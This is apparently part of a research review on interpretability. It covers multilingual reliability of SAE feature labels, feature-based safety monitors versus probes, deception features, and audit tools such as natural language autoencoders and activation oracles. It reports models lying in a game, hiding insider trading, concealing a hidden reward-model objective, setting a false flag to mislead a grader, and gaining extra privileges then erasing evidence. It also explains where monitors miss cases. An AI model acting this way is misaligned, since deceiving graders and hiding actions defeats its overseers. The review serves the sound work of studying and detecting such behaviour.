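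The same paper proposes a rule for choosing the layer in advance. The rule measures how similar the language directions are at each layer and picks layers where a shared component accounts for about half of the variation. For Gemma 2 9B, it picks layers 14 and 23. Layer 14 worked best for translation, but at layer 23 the multilingual SAE produced the intended language only 24% of the time. The rule narrows the search, but a user would still have to test the layers it suggests.

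### Would an English label predict steering in another language?

None of the steering studies described here tests whether a concept feature labelled from English text steers a model equally well on prompts in other languages. They show that steering can make a model switch to Spanish, but they don't test whether an "Olympic athletes" feature makes it talk about Olympic athletes when the user writes in Spanish.

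Some evidence suggests that steering a feature can have similar effects across languages. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues changed "opposite" to "synonym" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, they needed about the same steering strength in each language. Some features also promote the same word in several languages. For example, Liu and Deng list a feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B that promotes "your" in English, Thai and Lithuanian. Amplifying it would raise the scores of all these words, and the surrounding text could then determine which one the model writes.

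But "your" is an easy case, and a late-layer feature for a rarer concept may promote only English words. Steering with it in a Serbian conversation could then have little effect, or make the model switch to English. Checking the promoted tokens for Serbian words would be a quick first step, though it can't replace a steering test.

A direct test could steer with the same feature, at several coefficients, on the same prompts in English and Serbian. Native speakers would judge whether each reply contains the labelled concept, stays in the right language and makes sense. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the damage to the replies comes from changing the activations at all, whatever the feature. The best coefficient may differ between languages, so a feature that fails in Serbian at the best English coefficient might still work at another one.

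## Can labelled features be relied on as monitors?

A feature chosen only by its label is a weak basis for a monitor. In another language, it can miss many more cases while its alarms seem as accurate as before. In one small test, most features labelled for deception did not activate when a model lied. Detectors trained on marked examples do better in most comparisons, and their accuracy doesn't depend on feature labels. But a detector trained on English examples can also do much worse in other languages.

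### What the alarm depends on

Suppose a company wants to flag messages about bribery. The simplest monitor uses one SAE feature labelled "bribery" and flags a message whenever the feature's activation passes a cutoff. The label is the company's only reason for choosing that feature, so if the label is wrong, the monitor flags the wrong messages.

The company could instead collect messages that people have marked as being about bribery or not, and train a classifier on the strengths of many features. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives each message a score between 0 and 1:

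$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i f_i)}}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. A probe works the same way but replaces the sum with $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the raw activation. Neither the SAE classifier nor the probe uses the labels, so deleting them would not change their alarms. The labels only help an engineer understand which features the SAE classifier relies on.

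An SAE computes its features from the activation, so an SAE classifier has no information that a probe lacks. But if a few features already correspond to human concepts, a classifier that uses them might need fewer training examples or be less affected by mislabelled ones.

### Misses that don't show up in the alarms

Karne's figures for layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B can illustrate what happens to a single-feature monitor when the language changes. The features missed 7.3% of reworded English sentences and 34.6% of Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. They also fired on 5.5% of unrelated English sentences and 3.7% of unrelated Cyrillic ones. Suppose a monitor with these error rates reads 10,000 messages in each language, and 1% of them are relevant:

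| | English | Serbian in Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages flagged | 93 | 65 |
| Relevant messages missed | 7 | 35 |
| Unrelated messages flagged | 544 | 366 |
| All alarms (before rounding the parts) | 637 | 432 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 14.5% | 15.1% |

The monitor misses nearly five times as many relevant messages in Serbian, but about one alarm in seven is correct in both languages. A manager who reviews only alarms might think the monitor works better in Serbian, because it raises a third fewer alarms and a slightly larger share of them are correct.

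This happens because precision depends on the ratio between two rates. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are relevant, $s$ the sensitivity and $q$ the share of unrelated messages that set off the monitor, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)\,q}.$$

Switching from English to Cyrillic lowers $s$ by 29% and $q$ by 33%. The features fire less on everything, so the two changes nearly cancel out.

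To find the extra misses, someone has to read messages the monitor didn't flag. About one unflagged Cyrillic message in 280 is relevant, compared with one in 1,280 in English. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged Cyrillic messages would contain only three or four misses, which is too few for a good estimate. It is much more efficient to run the monitor on texts that native speakers have already confirmed contain the concept.

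The example is only illustrative, because Karne tested topic features such as "airport" with a method that favours English. Many of the missed Serbian sentences also didn't contain the labelled concept. The 1% figure is an assumption, and many safety problems are probably rarer. If only 0.1% of messages were relevant, about one alarm in 60 would be correct in either language.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Resampling the features gives an interval of 2.1% to 9.0% for unrelated English sentences, so the English precision could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. The rate also depends on the labelling model. The features that Karne kept because Gemini gave them content labels fired on 17.6% of unrelated English sentences and 12.9% of unrelated Cyrillic ones. With those features, only about 5% of alarms would be correct in either language. The interval for the 17.6% figure is 5% to 33%,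 which suggests that a few features that fire on a lot of text account for much of the average.

#### Would more features close the gap?

One possible remedy is to use several features and raise an alarm if any of them fires. Suppose three features each miss 34.6% of the relevant Cyrillic messages. Together they would miss only about 4% ($0.346^3$) if their misses were independent, but still 34.6% if they all missed the same messages.

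Real features probably fall in between. Suppose one relevant message in five contains wording so rare that no feature fires on it, and the features miss independently on the rest. For each feature to miss 34.6% of all relevant messages, it has to miss about 18% of the rest. The three together then miss about 20% of all relevant messages, and adding more features would barely lower that figure.

Extra features also add false alarms. Three features that each fire independently on 3.7% of unrelated messages would together flag 10.7% of those messages, and precision would fall from 15% to 8%. It may be better to combine a feature with a different kind of detector, such as a second language model that reads the message itself. Features from the same SAE share training data and a tokeniser, so they are more likely to fail together.

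### Deception features while a model lies

There is much less evidence on safety concepts than on topics. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked features labelled for deception while models lied in a game adapted from the party game Secret Hitler. The prompt makes the model the secret leader of one faction and gives it a transcript of earlier rounds, which ends with the other players demanding to know which side it is on. Answering honestly would probably lose the model the game. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

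The researchers then used words like "deception" and "dishonesty" to search for features in Gemma Scope SAEs. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The results were similar for some examples from another study, in which a simulated stockbroker hides its use of inside information from its managers.

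Deception features may stay inactive when a model lies because labels like "deception and betrayal" usually come from texts about deception. When a model claims to be a Liberal, nothing in the sentence is about deception, and the claim is false only because of the role the model was given. A feature could detect the topic of deception very well and never respond to the model's own lies. It could also activate when the model is honest, since the prompt introduces the game as one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections".

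"Deception" is therefore an ambiguous label for a monitor. It may mean that the text discusses deception or that the model is deceiving someone, and the top-activating examples mostly provide evidence about what the text discusses. A good test would give the model the Liberal role in an otherwise identical game, so that the same claim is true. A feature that detects lying should activate on the false claim but not on the true one.

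DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B. They adjusted over 100 features, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Turning any single deception feature all the way down did not make the model honest, although the same method stopped it from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented a lie but badly damaged the text. Amplifying the feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise wouldn't, so at least one of the labels had some connection to the behaviour.

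The paper describes its findings as preliminary. Each model played between two and 30 games, and the prompt began with an order to play ruthlessly to win. Under that order, a model may represent its answer as a move in a game rather than as a deception. If so, a deception feature might still fire when the model lies to a real user. The study gives good reason to distrust an untested "deception" feature, but it doesn't show how often such features miss deception in general.

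A second experiment in the paper did not use feature labels. The researchers wrote 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information, sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, and compared each feature's average strength in trades and refusals. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, the two groups formed visibly separate clusters.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the features would work as a detector. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features will differ between the groups by chance, so a fair test needs new prompts. The features with the largest differences had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These differences may arise only because an order to buy shares contains a quantity and a refusal doesn't, in which case a detector built on these features could flag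 legal trades.

### Choosing safety features by their behaviour

A team can first find features that respond to a safety concept and then label them, instead of searching existing labels. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safe-SAIL* for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, and released 1,758 labelled features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror.

The test started with 10,000 pairs of queries. In each pair, one query contains a safety concept and the other is a language model's rewrite, which removes the concept and changes as little else as possible. A feature became a candidate if it fired on enough of the queries with the concept and if those queries made up a large enough share of all the queries it fired on. This is much better evidence than a label alone, because the rewritten queries are difficult negatives and the test counts misses as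 well as false alarms.

A feature that passes can still be a poor monitor. Suppose it fires on 60 of 100 violent queries and on six of their 100 rewritten versions. Its precision on the pairs is $60/66 \approx 91\%$. If only 1% of real traffic is violent and the feature fires on 6% of everything else, its precision falls to about 9%. The real precision might be higher, because ordinary messages are usually less similar to violent queries than the rewritten versions are. Measuring it would require running the feature on ordinary traffic.

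The labels received modest scores. Weng and colleagues used a form of simulation scoring, which compares the activations predicted from a label with the actual activations. The average correlation was 0.33 for labels written by DeepSeek-R1, 0.29 for those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for those by QwQ-32B. Even at 0.33, the predictions account for only about a tenth of the variation in the activations. The measured response to the query pairs is therefore more useful for monitoring than the label.

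The number of safety features also depended heavily on the SAE's settings. In one layer, an SAE that allowed 20 features to fire at a time had 366 labelled safety features, while one that allowed 200 had 1,160. An SAE that allowed 2,000 had none, although it reconstructed the activations most accurately. Failing to find a feature for terrorism in a public directory is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent terrorism.

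#### Can a feature reverse its meaning?

A feature that means one thing in English and the opposite in another language would be a worse problem for a monitor than one that doesn't activate in that language. One feature appeared to reverse in this way in a small informal experiment with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The experiment used 200 harmful requests, each in a plain version and a version designed to get past the model's safeguards, with machine translations into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. The feature tended to be stronger when the model refused in English, but weaker when it refused in Japanese. Dozens of other features predicted refusals in English but mostly stopped doing so in the other languages.

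The statistics are too weak to establish that the feature's effect reverses in Japanese. Its English result had a p-value of 0.014, and a search through 16,384 features would produce about 230 results at least that strong by chance if all of them fired often enough to test. Chance would also produce roughly one feature per language that passes the usual 5% cutoff in English and shows an opposite effect as strong as the Japanese one. Features picked because they did well in English will tend to do worse on other data, including a second set of English requests.

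The way refusal was measured could also explain the change of sign. GPT-4o mini judged only the first 30 tokens of each reply. A Japanese refusal may open with a long polite phrase, so it could have counted some refusals as compliance. The test would be much better if it used longer replies, checked the translations and tried the chosen features on new requests.

### Do SAE classifiers beat probes?

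A company with labelled examples can train a classifier on many features instead of choosing one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE classifiers with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and public Gemma Scope SAEs.

For each task, they selected the features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

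To imitate the choice an engineer would face, the researchers picked for each task whichever method did best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier in only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test result.

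The team then looked for conditions in which SAEs should help. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped the class labels on up to half of the examples. On average, SAE classifiers gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 when it tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts. Ordinary probes did better than SAE-based ones, particularly on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. This result contributed to the DeepMind team's decision to do less research on SAEs.

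#### A correct label that only works in English

Kantamneni and colleagues also trained classifiers on eight tasks and tested them on altered data. In three of the tasks, they altered the data by changing its language. The SAE classifiers often lost more accuracy than ordinary logistic regression did.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the dictionary had a feature labelled for mentions of living rooms. Used alone, this feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. The label described the feature's behaviour in English very well but did not indicate this limit.

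They also checked whether misleading features caused the poor results. A language model ranked the features in a classifier by how relevant their labels were to the task, and the team removed those that seemed irrelevant. For the living-room task and one other, keeping only the most relevant feature improved the AUC on altered data by 0.02 and 0.05, a small part of the AUC lost when the data changed. Selecting features by label couldn't make a suitable feature work in French.

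Searching by label can also miss a very good feature. In a task about Italy, the best single feature had an AUC of 0.99, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone looking for a feature about Italy would not choose it. In another task, distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, a feature that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. The human texts in that dataset tended to end with a space and the ChatGPT texts with a full stop, so the feature's score reflected a quirk of the data. The researchers later found the same quirk with an ordinary probe.

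One result was more favourable to SAEs. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a panel of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the original grammaticality judgements. On these disputed sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the panel more often than an SAE classifier with 128 features did, and much more often than a probe. A single feature has little capacity to fit errors in the original judgements. But the three detectors were about equally accurate against the panel's judgements overall, so the single feature must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

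#### Reading the whole message

A monitor usually has to judge a whole message, and comparisons between SAEs and probes depend on how each method combines the message's tokens. If both use only the last token, SAE classifiers beat the alternatives in 2.2% of tasks. On a sample of 60 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE classifier each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, and it beat last-token probes 19.6% of the time.

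That comparison gives the SAE more text to work with, so the team built a probe that can also use every token. It learns two directions, $q$ and $v$, and scores a text by

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}.$$

The direction $v$ determines how much each token counts as evidence for the concept, and $q$ determines which tokens get the most weight. In a long email with one sentence about a bribe, the probe can learn to give that sentence nearly all the weight. With this probe available, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%.

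### Toxic language in five languages

The most favourable results for SAE classifiers come from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They summed each feature's strength over all the tokens of a text, set the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these values for every feature in the dictionary. They conclude that this method usually beats probes on tasks such as detecting toxic language and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

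The advantage of SAE features over raw activations mostly disappears in the paper's table for multilingual toxicity. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.794, and raw activations had 0.792. Across three layers of the base and chat models, on original and translated texts, the largest difference was 0.014, and SAE features did better in seven of the 12 comparisons. The paper also describes a lead of about 0.05 for SAE features in a separate comparison. In both cases, the SAE classifier used every token and the classifier trained on raw activations used only the last one, so part of any lead may come from using more of the text.

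The study is more useful as a test of whether a detector trained in English works in other languages. These are its results for SAE classifiers on the base model:

| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language | Overlap of top 20 features with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
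| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

Training on English worked fairly well for Russian but badly for Chinese. If half of the Chinese texts are toxic, random guessing would score about 0.5, so the Chinese score of 0.592 is not much better than chance. (The paper's text lists French as the fifth language, but its tables and plots show German.)

The loss from using English training data was smaller for languages that shared more of their top features with English. English shared about eight of its 20 most useful features with Russian and about two with Chinese. Four languages are too few to establish a pattern, but the order is consistent with an English-trained classifier failing because its features don't respond in the new language. Russian did best despite its different script, so an unfamiliar alphabet can't be the main obstacle.

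When Gallifant and colleagues translated the texts into English, the scores hardly changed, and the texts translated from Chinese still scored only 0.593. A feature's poor response to Chinese can't explain errors on an English translation. The people who marked the Chinese texts may have had a different idea of what counts as toxic, the insults may be specific to Chinese culture, or the translation may have softened them. In any of these cases, a feature that worked identically in every language wouldn't solve the problem, but Chinese training examples might.

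Other results from the study confirm that a useful classifier can rely on features with unhelpful labels. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a chat model would answer a factual question correctly. The F1 score was above 0.8 when the prompt included the right background text. Yet the top features from Gemma 2 9B included "cooking-related terms and ingredients" and "terms related to exercise and physical activity". Either the labels are incomplete or the classifier has learned which subjects the model tends to get wrong. An engineer couldn't tell which from the labels, and the answer affects how the classifier would perform on questions about a new subject.

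### From a probe to a working monitor

Probes are now used in commercial systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's research on probes that detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. This research informed the probes Google deployed. The researchers found that probes trained on short texts can do badly on long ones, and that fixing this took both a better way of combining tokens and more varied training data. A change of language poses the same kind of problem, because a detector trained on one range of inputs has to work on another, and its accuracy on the first doesn't predict how well it will do on the second.

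The same work found that probes make the most effective use of computation when combined with a language model that reads the text and makes its own judgement. A probe adds very little computation because the monitored model produces the activations anyway, so the probe can screen all the traffic and the slower model can read only what it flags. In the English half of the earlier example, the slower model would read 637 messages instead of 10,000, and it could reject most of the 544 false alarms.

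The second model can't recover messages that the first stage fails to pass on. If the first stage misses 35 of 100 relevant messages in Serbian Cyrillic, the whole system misses at least 35, however good the second model's Serbian is. A company could lower the alarm threshold for Serbian and let the second model deal with the extra false alarms, but it would still need Serbian messages that someone has checked to choose the new threshold. It could also use some of those messages to train a probe and the rest to compare the probe with the labelled feature.

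## What have feature labels added to audits of whole models?

Labelled features have given auditors some useful leads, but auditors have usually relied on other evidence to reach their conclusions. In a well-known exercise with a deliberately misaligned model, SAE features helped only when the SAE had been trained on the incriminating documents. SAEs also made little difference overall on a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Newer tools that describe a whole activation in sentences have sometimes done better, although their descriptions contain many false details. When auditors find nothing with any of these tools, that is weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviours.

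### Why an imperfect label can still help

A monitor has to work unattended on every message, but an auditor can follow up each result by hand. For an auditor, a label only needs to suggest something to check, perhaps by searching the training data or trying new prompts. If an auditor looks into twenty features that fired unexpectedly and only two of their labels point to a real problem, finding those two may still be worth the time spent on the other eighteen.

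Misses also matter less when an auditor only wants to know whether a problem exists. If a feature fires on the problem in English but not in Serbian, the auditor can still learn about it from the English transcripts. That doesn't help if the problem occurs only in Serbian, or if the auditor wants to report that the model has no such problem.

### A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four human teams a model with a hidden objective, without telling them what the objective was. Three of the teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

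The model aimed to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, which grades another model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku acquired this aim. It first learned from documents about a made-up Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor's task is to find the common cause of these behaviors, so noticing the preference for chocolate is not enough.

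In a later version of the exercise, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language-model agents as auditors. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful SAE may have worked as a complicated search engine for suspicious documents. They also note that success in the earlier work depended on access to the training data.

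Their own SAE, trained only on generic text, had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. Accurate labels therefore did not give the auditor the answer. An SAE trained mostly on English could similarly lack a feature for a concept that the model learned mainly from Serbian documents.

### A feature found by its effect

OpenAI researchers used a label differently in their work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. They steered the original model with SAE features to find which ones pushed it towards misalignment. Feature 10 had the strongest effect, and they labelled it only after finding that effect.

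*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, among training documents, this feature fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's safeguards, it fired most on those meant to give the assistant a different character. The researchers therefore named it the "toxic persona" feature. They argue that it represents a type of character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

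This is better evidence than a directory label, because the researchers knew the feature's effect before they named it. An auditor who searched a directory for "misalignment" or "bad advice" might never have found a feature whose top examples were quotations from villains.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

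Steering results like these show that a feature *can* cause the behaviour, but not that it normally does. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an intervention changed a model's answer through a route that the model didn't otherwise use. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may have two routes to the same behaviour, and removing a feature it uses may then change nothing.

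### How a natural language autoencoder describes an activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short English text about the whole activation and has no dictionary of features to label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of an ordinary word and writes four or five short passages about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those passages alone.

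If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $\hat{h}(z)$ the reconstruction, training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

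This loss does not require the text to be readable or true. When both copies started without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the team first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. That brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded texts that led to good reconstructions and penalised those that moved too far from the original style. An NLA's readable style therefore starts from Claude's guesses about what models think, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

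NLAs are also expensive. At about 500 tokens of description per activation, covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens would take roughly five million tokens.

### What the descriptions suggested about Claude

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. These are some of the cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, including one they studied separately from the audits:

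| Behaviour | What the NLA suggested | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and other languages | The model took the user for a native speaker of that language | Training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies |
| Opus 4.6 reported 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | The model relied on an answer it had already worked out | SAE features for the ending "91" fired on the original problem |
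| Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and set a flag denying it | The flag was a trick to mislead a grader | The flag was visibly false; a related experiment on Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.6 ended a couplet with "rabbit" | The model planned the rhyme a line ahead | Editing the plan to "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time |

The language case is the most convincing, because the description led researchers to look for faulty training data, which they found. They also counted the language names in the descriptions for five transcripts where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The eventual language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it, while other foreign languages rarely appeared. But the prompts were in English, so this result is not evidence that NLAs describe Russian or Arabic text accurately.

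Researchers can also use labelled SAE features to check a hypothesis, as they did in the case of the rigged tool. They got the hypothesis from the NLA, then checked it with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer. The graph indicated that the model drew more on its earlier answer than on the tool's result. A label like "ends in 91" is more trustworthy for such a check than "deception" because it is much easier to test.

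The support for the grader case is weaker. The flag is visibly false, but the only evidence of why the model set it comes from the NLA. In the related experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave more odd numbers. But its behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the effect did not reappear on Claude's public interface.

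Later audits used NLAs in similar ways. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers training Claude Opus 4.8 used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. An early version of Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Here too, the motive is an interpretation, although an outside auditor could verify that the model removed the evidence.

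#### Finding the hidden objective without the training data

NLAs did better than SAEs on the model with the hidden objective. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor with an NLA found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and then read NLA output describing this as a known reward-model bias.

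The result probably overstates the benefit of NLAs a little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed the NLA at a layer where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rules gave it too little. When auditors could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, they found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit.

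### Can a false description pass the test?

An NLA's text can score well by identifying the right activation, even if it explains that activation incorrectly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description that says a state fires on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the part about bad news, or replacing it with a false motive, would hardly change the score.

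*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a version of this on one released NLA. The reconstructor turned the NLA's description of an activation and a rival description back into activations, and the description that produced the closer match to the real activation won. The NLA's description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. It won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons against a copy of itself with one claim made false. The standard error is 6.7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 73%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing.

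The test was small and comes from a draft paper, but it was easy for the NLA because a human auditor can't compare a description with the activation. It also covered only claims about the conversation, which a reader can check against the transcript. Claims about what a model intends are harder to check and matter more in an audit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own NLAs. For one text on Korean history, the NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. Deleting true claims from descriptions hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users still rely mainly on the reconstruction score.

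Broad themes were more often correct than details, and claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more often correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading NLAs for themes. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. The judge can only assess claims it can verify from the text, so this training doesn't solve the problem of false claims about motives.

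### Does the model know that it is being tested?

An auditor who sees a model behave well in a test needs to know whether the model recognised that it was being tested. To estimate this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had another model check the resulting descriptions for signs of suspicion. They counted a response as suspicious if at least one of its descriptions showed such signs.

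Anthropic reports that 16% of responses on a test of destructive coding showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. These signs became more common when researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and stayed the same or became less common when they made the test prompts more realistic.

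Šekrst and Geld object that the NLA might be detecting something else that would change in the same way, such as artificial wording. This is a fair objection to the claim that the model *believes* it is in a test, but an auditor may not need to settle it. If the descriptions pick out prompts that look artificial, the auditor already has a good reason to rewrite those prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

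The same experiment also shows that a lack of suspicion in the NLA descriptions is weak evidence that the model has none. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes said openly that it suspected a test, but the NLA measure detected suspicion less often than the model stated it. Even the tokens next to these statements had descriptions with no sign of suspicion. Sampling only some tokens makes suspicion easier to miss. If 1% of a response's tokens had descriptions that mentioned suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens would include none of them about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$).

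### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a specific question, such as "Is the user a woman?", from a model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the language model to do this. They put a placeholder in the question and, at an early layer, add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$ at matching length:

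$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The training set has about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions a model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle must predict nearby words.

The researchers then tried the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. On models that hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On models that follow hidden coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. The third task was to find out which gender a model assumed its user to be. This was the only task where the best earlier method of reading the internals was SAE-based, and the oracle did better there too. On two of the three tasks, oracles at least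 matched the best methods that use only prompts.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often give wrong answers and will answer even when they have little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activation and answer from that, in which case the auditor could have read the text instead. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Rewording the questions raised or lowered the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own oracles by up to ten points. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names.

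A measure of confidence would help an auditor decide which answers to follow up. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five such measures on models with a secret word. For free-text answers, the best method was to ask the oracle the same question twenty times and measure how often its answers agreed. Tuning this method required only five known secret words. Having the oracle score each possible answer works better if the auditor can list them in advance, but an auditor looking for an unknown problem usually can't. Agreement between answers also may not be a reliable measure of confidence for questions about motives, since it was tested on secret words.

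### Which tools help an auditor most?

*AuditBench* compares these tools on 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues made the models by training Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of stopping the model from confessing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

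| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Another model writes varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Another model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

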